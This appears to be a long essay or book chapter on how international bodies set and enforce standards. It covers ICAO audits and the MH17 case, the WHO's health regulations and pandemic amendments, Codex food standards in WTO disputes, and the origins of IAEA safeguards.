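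Audit scores are a poor guide to whether a particular flight is safe. Indonesia raised its score from about 45 percent in the mid-2010s to about 80 percent in 2017, a real improvement in its regulation. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found faults in the maintenance, the crew's response and the design of the aircraft, which the American regulator had certified. An audit of Indonesia could hardly have caught a design flaw that the American regulator had missed.

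The scores are also hard to test against accidents. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that most countries, including many with weak regulators, have none in a given year. Flying has become much safer since 1999, but aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training improved over the same period, and richer countries tend to have both newer aircraft and better-funded regulators. A low score is good evidence that a government cannot reliably find and fix safety problems, but much weaker evidence of how many people will die as a result.

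### The MH17 decision

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council, citing Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Member states added the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

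Under Article 84, the Council decides disputes about the Convention that states cannot settle by negotiation, and the parties to a dispute cannot vote on it. The Council had long avoided using this power fully. Disputes before the MH17 case ended in settlements or stalled over whether the Council could hear them. Russia withdrew from the MH17 proceedings in June 2024, arguing that the Council had no jurisdiction, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. The Council continued the proceedings without Russia.

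On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. Its written decision of 30 June ordered the three governments to begin negotiating full reparation immediately and in good faith, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Eleven Years Since the Downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17* (2025). In July the European Court of Human Rights separately held Russia responsible for the deaths.

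Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025, "on all grounds", AP (2025) reported. Its main argument rests on Article 89, which says that in case of war the Convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states involved. Russia says the Convention therefore did not apply to the conflict in eastern Ukraine and the Council had no power to hear the case. As a fallback, it disputes the evidence, the standard of proof and the finding that Russia was responsible, according to the American Society of International Law.

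The argument about war is serious, because the drafters of 1944 plainly did not want civil aviation rules to constrain armies. But if Article 89 removed every duty in every armed conflict, the ban on shooting down airliners would lapse where they are in most danger. The Council took a middle position. It held that military operations that comply with international humanitarian law do not violate Article 3 *bis*, which implies that operations that break that law can violate the article.

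Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, goes further, arguing that a state that starts a war illegally cannot use the war to suspend its obligations. Pezzano concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in that part of Ukraine in 2014.

Russia's wider objection to the Council's jurisdiction has a less promising precedent. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and Qatar complained to the Council. The four argued that the real dispute was about much more than aviation. The International Court of Justice ruled that the Council could still hear the case (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020*, 2020). This was only the second appeal from the Council that the Court had heard (*Appeal Relating to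 the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*). The states ended their dispute before the Council reached the merits.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have brought a case before the ICAO Council against Iran, whose forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. The Council rejected Iran's objection to its jurisdiction. This led to another appeal to the ICJ, which Iran filed in April 2025 (Iran's application to the ICJ, 2025).

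The Convention's penalties fall more heavily on airlines than on governments. If the Council decides that an airline is not obeying a final ruling, Article 87 obliges every member to keep that airline out of its airspace. Article 88 requires the Assembly to suspend the vote of a government in default, both in the Assembly and in the Council. This would have little effect on Russia, which has no Council seat. The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026) reports that Russia failed to win a seat in 2022 and 2025 and did not stand when the Assembly filled the four new seats in November 2026. ATC News' *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (2026) reports that the next election is in 2028.

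Neither penalty is available yet. Under Article 86, an appeal automatically suspends a Council decision unless it concerns an airline's conduct, in which case it stays in effect unless the Council decides otherwise. *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said in November 2026 that the MH17 decision was frozen and that the Court had begun to consider the merits. Until the Court rules, the Council's decision does not even oblige Russia to negotiate.

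## The WHO and health regulations from 1951 to the pandemic amendments

Other governments help enforce ICAO's standards, since countries that fall short can lose access to foreign airports. In international health, other governments often punish the country that follows the rules. A government that promptly reports an outbreak may find its exports refused and its citizens turned away at borders, which it might have avoided, at least for a while, by staying quiet.

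Governments first tried to agree on rules for epidemics in 1851, when France invited eleven other states to Paris. Each sent a doctor and a diplomat. They wanted common limits on how long a port could hold ships arriving from places with cholera, plague or yellow fever, but they couldn't agree on whether cholera was contagious. Britain, with its large merchant fleet, had the most to lose from long quarantines. Few states ratified the resulting treaty. Governments didn't produce a treaty that took effect until the seventh conference, in 1892, and it dealt only with cholera on the route through the Suez Canal. More treaties followed, each binding a different set of states.

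### The power to make regulations

The founders of the WHO gave it a way to avoid this patchwork. Article 21 of its Constitution, which took effect in 1948, lets the World Health Assembly adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including quarantine and other measures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, and the safety and labeling of medicines. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can adopt a regulation, though members usually act by consensus. Under Article 22, a regulation binds all members except those that reject it or enter a reservation before a deadline.

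On other subjects, the Assembly must use Article 19, which lets it adopt ordinary treaties. Two thirds of the members voting must approve the text, and it binds only the states that later accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Members must consider the treaty within eighteen months and give their reasons if they reject it. The Assembly has used Article 19 only twice, for a convention on tobacco in 2003 and for the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. The United States signed the tobacco convention in 2004 but is not bound by it because it never ratified it, whereas a regulation under Article 22 would have bound it unless it objected.

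The WHO's opt-out is stricter than ICAO's in one respect. An ICAO member can file a difference from a standard years after the standard takes effect, but a WHO member that misses the deadline for rejecting a regulation is bound by it.

The Assembly has left most of this power unused. It has issued regulations only on the spread of disease and on the naming of diseases and causes of death. Its standards for medicines are recommendations, as are the food standards that the WHO develops with the UN's food agency.

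### Short lists and hidden outbreaks

In 1951 the Assembly replaced the old treaties with the International Sanitary Regulations, which it renamed the International Health Regulations in 1969. They first covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), from PAHO, the WHO's regional organization for the Americas, recounts that by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. Smallpox had been eradicated. The Assembly never added AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981.

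The Regulations required governments to report cases of the listed diseases quickly. In return, other governments could not impose health measures on a reporting country's travelers and goods beyond those the Regulations allowed. States broke both rules. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries blocked its food exports, and it lost hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism. The WHO could only point out that the bans were unjustified. Other governments could see Peru's losses, and some reported cholera as ordinary diarrhea or did not report it at all.

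The WHO also depended on governments for information. If a government denied an outbreak, the organization had no clear right to contradict it, even when newspapers and doctors were describing cases. In 1995 the Assembly called for a substantial revision of the regulations, but the work went slowly until a new disease made it urgent.

### SARS and the 2005 revision

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. Rumors had reached the WHO before China first reported the disease to it on 11 February 2003, giving a figure of 305 cases. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The Regulations did not require China to report SARS, because it was not on their list of notifiable diseases.

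The WHO still issued a global alert in March 2003 and then advised people to postpone trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing and Toronto. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew its advice about Toronto within a week. No rule clearly gave the organization power to issue such warnings over a government's objections. But the SARS outbreak ended in July with about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths, and most governments thought the WHO had done well. In May, the Assembly had already asked the WHO's Director-General to take unofficial reports into account.

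Members adopted new Regulations in May 2005, which took effect in June 2007. States must now report any event that may be an international emergency, whatever its cause, including chemical and radioactive releases and unknown diseases. The WHO may collect information from sources other than governments, and the Director-General may declare a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest level of alert until the recent amendments. States largely wrote into law what the WHO had already done during SARS, but they also added procedures for consulting governments on the use of its new powers.

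### One outbreak, from hospital to declaration

Suppose a hospital in country A admits nine people with severe pneumonia in one week. Two die, and two nurses who treated them fall ill. Tests rule out influenza and SARS.

Officials in A turn to Annex 2 of the Regulations, a decision chart. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, must be reported even if there is only one case. For anything unknown, the officials have to answer four questions:

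1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country that answers "yes" to two of the questions must report to the WHO. The deaths and the sick nurses make the impact serious, and an unidentified pneumonia is unusual, so A must report even if no patient has traveled. The fourth question treats a likely foreign overreaction as a reason to report, although A's trade ministry sees it as the main reason not to.

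A government must report an event within 24 hours of assessing it. The 24 hours begin only when officials finish their assessment, so a government that is slow to look at the evidence can delay its duty to report, though a separate rule expects national authorities to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

If A says nothing, the WHO may still learn of the cases from a local news site. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains most of the regulations' current text, including the procedure for this situation. The WHO must ask A to verify the report, and A has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever information it has. The WHO then offers to help assess the risk, possibly by sending experts. If A refuses, the WHO may tell other states what it knows.

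The Director-General consults the country where the outbreak is occurring before declaring an emergency, but that country has no veto. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts, at least one of whom the country has nominated. The committee only advises, and in July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox an emergency although his committee was divided. This was one of eight emergency declarations between 2009 and 2024.

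A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, such as screening departing passengers at airports. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless renewed. States are therefore bound to report but not to carry out the measures the WHO calls for in an emergency.

### What the revision left out

The 2005 Regulations gave the WHO no right to enter a country or take samples, and they contain no sanctions. States that disagree about the Regulations can negotiate, ask the Director-General to mediate or agree to arbitration, but no standing body rules on whether a government reported in time.

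States accepted a duty to build basic capacities, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, within five years. By 2014 only about a third reported having done so. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the WHO introduced evaluations in which a team of foreign experts visits a country and scores its preparedness. These evaluations remain voluntary, whereas ICAO's members made their audits mandatory.

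It isn't clear that mandatory visits would have predicted much. The United States invited evaluators in 2016 and scored well in most areas, yet it later reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. Evaluators could count laboratories but had little way to predict how politicians would behave or whether the public would trust those politicians.

### COVID-19

The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the website of the city's health commission and from an email service that tracks outbreaks. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day. China replied on 3 January 2020, after the 24 hours that the Regulations allow. The new right to use unofficial sources had worked in that the WHO could ask about an outbreak that a government had not reported to it.

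China's answers were the larger problem. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before a Shanghai team published the genome on 11 January, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. The Regulations require countries to follow a first report with "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information. China very probably fell short of that standard, but nobody had the authority to rule on whether it had. The WHO praised China in public, but its officials complained privately that they were getting too little information, according to recordings that the Associated Press obtained. The WHO had a strong reason to stay polite, because it could enter China only by invitation.

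The Emergency Committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the declaration could have come at the first meeting. But the extra week probably mattered less than how slowly governments responded afterward. Many did little in February and moved only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations. Faster reporting from China would have saved time, though it's doubtful that most governments would have used that time well.

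Governments did act quickly on travel, against the WHO's advice. Tedros recommended no travel restrictions on 30 January, and the next day the United States said it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By late April nearly every country had some travel restrictions.

These bans did not necessarily break the rules. Article 43 lets a state go further than the WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would protect it equally well. The state must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours of imposing a measure that seriously disrupts travel. Some lawyers argued in early 2020 that many of the bans failed these tests. However, Australia and New Zealand kept their borders largely closed until most of their people were vaccinated and had few COVID-19 deaths in that time, so the WHO's advice now looks wrong for some countries.

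The rules did worse at protecting countries that report outbreaks. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant and quickly reported it. Within days dozens of countries had banned travelers from southern Africa, including those from countries that had not yet detected the variant. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for good science. Peru had faced similar treatment after reporting an outbreak thirty years earlier.

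### The 2024 amendments

The independent panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Member states did not grant the WHO either power. They also declined to create an intermediate alert for events short of an international emergency.

The negotiations began with an American proposal, which the WHO sent to all governments in January 2022. States eventually submitted more than 300 amendments, and the Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call these amendments the most significant reform since the Regulations were adopted. That is true, but the only earlier amendments dealt with yellow fever certificates and the deadlines for future amendments.

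The amendments add a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that threatens to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning, which it lacked in 2020. When a state refuses help, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other states about a grave event. Each state must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations.

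Developing countries had asked for a new fund and for fairer access to vaccines. The amendments created a body to coordinate existing sources of money and required the WHO to help countries obtain medical products during an emergency. The duties on states are "subject to applicable law and available resources". The United States and the European Union had wanted a committee to review compliance. Members agreed on a committee that can help states carry out the Regulations but cannot find them in breach.

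Writing for the South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2025) still considers the amendments a significant diplomatic achievement, given the nationalist pressures and false claims about the WHO surrounding them. Keeping almost every government in the process was an achievement, but it also helps explain why the text is so cautious.

Under the opt-out rule, governments had ten months to opt out after the Director-General formally notified them of the amendments on 19 September 2024. The British government reviewed the amendments and let all of them apply, according to an answer in the UK Parliament. Eleven states sent rejections: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they first needed parliamentary approval and would withdraw their rejections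 once they had it.

The 2024 amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. By 2026 they applied to 184 of the 197 parties, including Germany, according to Shideed and Barragán Montes in *Update from the World Health Organization*. Nine parties were still under the previous version. The other four (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) were under an older one because they had also rejected the 2022 amendments that shortened the deadlines. Those four had until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 amendments.

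An ordinary treaty would have been unlikely to bind 184 states within a decade. But an opt-out rule depends on governments having enough time to object, and ten months is short for a country whose parliament has to pass a law. Fewer governments might have rejected the amendments under the old eighteen-month period. Members had shortened it so that future amendments would take effect sooner, but the change delayed these ones for several members.

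### The United States leaves

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that they "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy", as quoted in 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. His warning is hard to reconcile with the Regulations, which leave the WHO's recommendations non-binding and expressly recognize each state's right to make its own health laws. The critics have a better case about procedure, since under an opt-out rule a country can acquire new legal duties without its legislature voting on them.

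By then the United States was already leaving the WHO. President Donald Trump had started to withdraw the country in 2020, but his successor, Joe Biden, reversed the decision. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025 and paused American payments. The WHO Constitution has no exit clause, but Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice when it approved membership in 1948. In the American government's view, its membership ended on 22 January 2026.

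The WHO lost its largest government donor, the United States. But states outside the organization, such as Liechtenstein, can join the Regulations, and Shideed and Barragán Montes still listed the United States as a party to them in 2026. That helps explain why the United States rejected the amendments even though it was leaving the WHO.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

*The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* lists among the main shortcomings of the 2005 Regulations that they did not cover "deep prevention", meaning efforts to stop new diseases from emerging (Berman and Sharma, 2024). The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, does cover prevention, along with research, manufacturing and supply chains. It is a treaty under Article 19, and sixty states must ratify it before it takes effect. States cannot sign it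 until members finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

The dispute behind the annex goes back at least to around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending the WHO samples of a dangerous bird flu because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences within days of an outbreak, while poorer countries want something in return for sharing them. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produce them, and would donate at least half of that. The annex has to specify who must share what, and when the companies' obligations begin.

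Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. In July the African countries and the European Union put forward rival designs, described in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). Both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and sequences should be held, the terms on which others could use them, and when users would owe something in return. States also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts, as more than 80 of them have wanted, or only minimum terms for the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. Complete contracts would give poorer countries more certainty but leave companies less room to bargain.

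A round of talks in September ended without consensus even on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", though delegates said their positions were getting closer (Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026)). In October the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against (Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026)). Governments give up little by supporting a declaration, but the annex would commit their companies to give up part of their production when voters at home want all of it.

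The next round ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But the annex was still unfinished, and governments aimed to put it to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). If the Assembly approves it, countries can start ratifying the agreement, which needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

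## Codex Alimentarius and how trade law gave voluntary food standards force

The WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) write food standards through the Codex Alimentarius Commission. These standards are only recommendations, but since 1995 a government with stricter rules than Codex recommends has risked a trade dispute that could end in higher tariffs on its exports. This risk comes from two treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is not a UN agency.

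The FAO and the WHO set up the Codex Alimentarius (Latin for "food code") between 1961 and 1963, and nearly every country belongs to it. Its standards cover, for example, how much pesticide may remain on an apple and which fish a company may sell as sardines. Committees of government delegates write the drafts and members comment on them, in a process of up to eight steps. The full Commission adopts the final text at Step 8. For additives and animal drugs, a separate committee of scientists assesses the risks first. For drugs, delegates then set a maximum residue limit, the largest amount that may remain in meat or milk.

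Codex used to rely on governments to announce that they accepted its standards, and many never did. In 1993 the Codex Alimentarius Commission called for more countries to accept them and wanted its secretariat to encourage the industrialized importing countries in particular. In October 1995 a British minister, Angela Browning, told Parliament that Codex residue limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard 1995). That was correct and still is, but by then a country that ignored the limits could have to defend itself under WTO law.

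### The food safety agreement of 1995

Governments that cut tariffs worry that their trading partners will use health rules to keep foreign food out. Some strict rules do protect health, so trade negotiators needed a way to tell those rules from disguised trade barriers, and Codex already had many standards they could use for comparison. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* took effect with the WTO itself on 1 January 1995. It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and pests. For food safety, it defines international standards as those of Codex.

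Under Article 3.1, members "shall base" their measures on international standards where these exist. Under Article 3.2, a measure that goes further and conforms to a standard counts as necessary to protect health and is "presumed to be consistent" with the agreement. Article 3.3 allows stricter measures "if there is a scientific justification", or if the government has followed the agreement's rules on assessing risk in choosing a higher level of protection.

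If Codex allows 2 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of apples and Country A copies that limit into its law, any exporter who complains starts at a disadvantage. If Country B allows only half a milligram, it must normally notify other members of its draft rule and consider their comments, and it must explain its reasons if an exporting country asks. If that country brings a case, B can keep its rule only if a risk assessment supports the lower limit. A small ministry with few toxicologists therefore has a good reason to copy Codex.

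The WTO also has a much stronger way of settling disputes than Codex does. A panel hears the case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of judges. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

### Beef hormones

Many American and Canadian farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the EU, banned the practice in the 1980s and applied the ban to imported meat. But in July 1995, Codex members decided that three natural hormones needed no residue limits and set limits for two synthetic ones, according to Food Law News (1997). The United States and Canada challenged the European ban at the WTO in 1996.

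The panel ruled against the EC in August 1997. It reasoned that a measure is "based on" a standard only if it gives the same level of protection as the standard. The EC allowed no added hormones, so its ban could not be based on the Codex texts.

The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading in January 1998. It noted that the agreement uses "based on" in some places and "conform to" in others, and presumed the drafters had chosen the words deliberately. A measure can be based on a standard while including only some of its elements. The judges also pointed out that the agreement describes common standards as a future goal, whereas the panel's reading would have turned Codex recommendations into "binding norms" immediately. They would not assume that sovereign states had accepted so heavy a duty without clearer words.

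They described stricter protection as a government's own right rather than an exception it must justify, so a complaining country must first make a case against a stricter rule. They also let governments consider risks that laboratories cannot measure, such as farmers misusing the drugs, and did not require proof of any minimum level of risk.

The EC still lost because its evidence was too weak. Every food safety measure needs a risk assessment that reasonably supports it, and the general studies the EC had linking the hormones to cancer did not examine the residues left in meat from treated cattle. The judges did not share the panel's suspicion that the ban was a disguised way of protecting European farmers, and departing from Codex would not have been enough on its own to condemn the ban. But if the EC had adopted the Codex limits, it would have had the benefit of the presumption and would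 probably never have had to produce supporting evidence.

Europe did not lift the ban. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European trade a year, according to the WTO. Arbitrators allowed $116.8 million, and in July 1999 the United States imposed 100 percent duties on a list of European products, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The EU amended the ban in 2003 and said it now complied. A second round of litigation ended in 2008 with a mixed result that let both the sanctions and the ban continue, according to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farm lobby.

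The two sides then bargained, and in 2009 Europe agreed to admit 20,000 tons a year of beef from untreated cattle duty-free, rising to 45,000 tons in the fourth year, as USTR (2009) announced. American producers had to share this quota with other countries, so a further deal in 2019 gave them a share that would grow to 35,000 tons over seven years, according to USTR. Canada gave up its right to retaliate in 2017, after a wider trade agreement with the EU, as Miles reported for Reuters. Europe kept its ban throughout, first by accepting tariffs on its exports and then by letting in more untreated beef. A small exporter, less able than a rich market to bear the same tariffs, might well have dropped the ban.

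### Sardines

Codex mattered more directly in a dispute about canned fish. Peru exports *Sardinops sagax*, a Pacific species. A 1989 EC regulation allowed companies to sell only *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in European and nearby waters, as preserved sardines. A Codex standard that members had adopted in 1978 reserved the plain word "sardines" for the European fish, but let sellers call twenty other species "X sardines", where X could be a country, an area, the species or its common name. Under that standard, companies could have sold Peru's fish as "Peruvian sardines".

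Peru relied on the WTO's other treaty on product rules, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, because the name on a can is not a safety matter. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards "as a basis for" their technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about products, including their labels. Governments need not use a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to achieve a legitimate aim.

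The WTO Appellate Body's ruling, *European Communities* (2002), addresses the EC's defenses in turn. The EC argued that its regulation was older than the treaty. The judges answered that the duty covers existing rules that are still in use. The EC then argued that only standards adopted by consensus count. But the treaty's drafters took most of their definition of a standard from a guide that requires consensus, and left that requirement out.

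Europe also said it had used the part of the standard that reserves the plain name for the European species. The judges looked at all the parts dealing with the name and found that one allowed what the European rule prohibited. A standard cannot be the basis for a rule that contradicts it. They gave little weight to Europe's claim that the regulation did not concern other fish, which they compared to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 does not concern people under 16.

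Europe won only on the burden of proof, so Peru had to show that the Codex standard would serve Europe's aims, such as keeping consumers from being misled. Peru succeeded because the evidence did not establish that shoppers in most EC countries had always taken "sardines" to mean only the European fish.

In July 2003 the EC changed its rule and the two sides settled the case, according to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1181/2003* (2003) lets companies sell the other species as "sardines" followed by the full Latin name, because the Commission thought a country's name alone did not distinguish the fish well enough. Peruvian exporters therefore had to print "Sardinops sagax" beside "sardines", so the EC kept some control over the details even though it had lost.

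The sardine standard that Codex delegates approved in 1978 was a recommendation. It gained legal force seventeen years later, without another vote in Codex, because governments joined the WTO. By joining, they also in effect agreed in advance to give weight to whatever Codex adopted later. This is called adoption by reference, and the climate treaties also use it to make the IPCC's methods for counting emissions compulsory. It gives governments a reason to fight over every new standard.

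### Closer votes in Codex

At its 1995 session, the Codex Alimentarius Commission welcomed the "new role" of its standards in trade law, then took up the proposed limits for growth hormones. European countries wanted to wait for a scientific conference later that year, but they narrowly lost a vote to adjourn, and the limits passed by four votes.

The next such fight was over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The scientific committee had found the proposed limits safe, but the EU bans the drug, and members failed to agree on the limits in 2010 and 2011. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. The 1995 counts below come from that session's report. The 2012 counts come from the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), except for the abstentions, which come from FAO (2012).

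| Session | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Adjourn the hormone debate | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt the hormone limits | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 2012 | Vote on ractopamine in secret | 92 | 41 | not given |
| 2012 | Go ahead with a vote on adoption | 68 | 64 | not given |
| 2012 | Adopt the ractopamine limits | 69 | 67 | 7 |

The United States had asked for the secret ballot in 1995, and the EC's observer complained that it made Codex less transparent, but the EU asked for a secret ballot in 2012.

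China, India and Russia also opposed the ractopamine limits, according to a note by the Council of the European Union (2012). Draft conclusions in the Council's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) link the dispute directly to WTO law, which had given Codex texts "increased legal relevance". The conclusions argued that such slim majorities damage the credibility of standards, and suggested stopping work early on any draft standard that clearly could not reach consensus. The EU kept its ban. The United States had won the vote, but it also said that votes should be rare.

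Consensus has a drawback too, because it lets a determined minority block a standard indefinitely. Limits for a growth hormone given to dairy cows had been stuck at Step 8 since 1995, and twenty years later members postponed them again after a very long debate, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015). Members also tried to block standards at earlier stages. At the 2012 session, the EU and others opposed even asking scientists to assess zilpaterol, another growth promoter, on the grounds that the EU would block the result anyway. The Codex Commission sent it for assessment, and members adopted limits for it in 2023, again by a vote.

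Trade law does not explain all of this conflict. Members had already refused to adopt hormone limits in 1991, before the WTO existed, and people who dislike hormones in beef would have objected anyway. But delegates plainly had the WTO in mind. The Codex Alimentarius Commission recorded that, at a later session, some wanted to change the title of food inspection guidelines to avoid unexpected consequences in trade law. A WTO official told them that the title would probably make no difference. Members adopted the guidelines by 46 votes to 16, and the United States objected that members had not had time to study the legal effects.

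### Standards beyond food

Under the agreement on technical barriers, the reasoning in the sardines case applies to nearly all goods. Unlike the food safety rules, the agreement does not list approved standards bodies, so "relevant international standards" can include those of the ITU, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The ISO and the IEC are not UN bodies, and their members are national standards organizations, many of them private. Engineers employed by manufacturers do much of the drafting, so standards written largely by companies can limit what a parliament may require of household products. They could also limit what it requires of AI built into goods, though the agreement does not cover services.

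Without a list, governments can argue about which bodies qualify. In 2012 the Appellate Body considered American rules for labeling tuna as "dolphin-safe", which Mexico had challenged. *Tuna* (2012), a post on a trade-law blog, reports that the judges accepted that a body might qualify even if it had issued only one standard. But they also examined whether its work was recognized, transparent and open. The dolphin standard did not qualify because countries could join the group behind it only by invitation. This gives standards bodies a reason to admit more countries, since standards from a closed group carry less weight in a dispute.

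### What trade law cannot do

Both agreements restrict how governments regulate but don't require them to regulate. A country that sets no limit on a drug residue breaks no WTO rule, however dangerous the residue is. Exporters have little reason to complain about lax rules, so the pressure falls mainly on strict ones. Trade also creates some pressure for stricter standards, because farmers who want to sell abroad must meet the importing country's limits, and many countries take those from Codex. But this protects foreign customers more than people at home.

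Nobody inspects a country's food laws on the WTO's behalf, and only another member can bring a case against those laws. Members also question one another's rules in WTO committees, which is cheaper than litigation and probably settles many more disagreements.

The threat of losing a case has also weakened. The United States accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Some members have agreed to use arbitrators instead, as the EU and Türkiye did in a dispute over medicines described in the WTO's *Arbitration Reports*. The United States has not joined the standing arrangement for such appeals, so if it lost a case like hormones or sardines today, it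 could prevent the ruling from binding it.

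## IAEA safeguards and how inspection rights grew

The IAEA sends its own inspectors into countries' nuclear plants, and neither the WTO nor the WHO has a similar power. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have these inspectors in mind. The agency gained most of its inspection rights between 1957 and 1997, often after a government had found a way around the earlier ones. Each state had to agree before the new rights applied to it, except Iraq after its defeat in 1991.

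### Eisenhower's fuel bank

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union had rejected a 1946 American plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Since then, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, so secrecy had failed to keep the technology in the United States. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and other nuclear material to the new agency. It would store the material so that nobody could use it in a bomb, and supply it for electricity, farming and medicine.

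In 1954, Soviet diplomats pointed out that reactors produce plutonium, which can also be used in bombs, so spreading civil reactors might spread the means of making weapons. They were right, which is why the IAEA needed inspectors.

Eighty-one countries approved the IAEA Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Under it, a country that received nuclear help through the agency would promise in return not to use that help for any military purpose, and would let inspectors check. The Statute also gave the agency tasks in research and safety, where it mostly advises.

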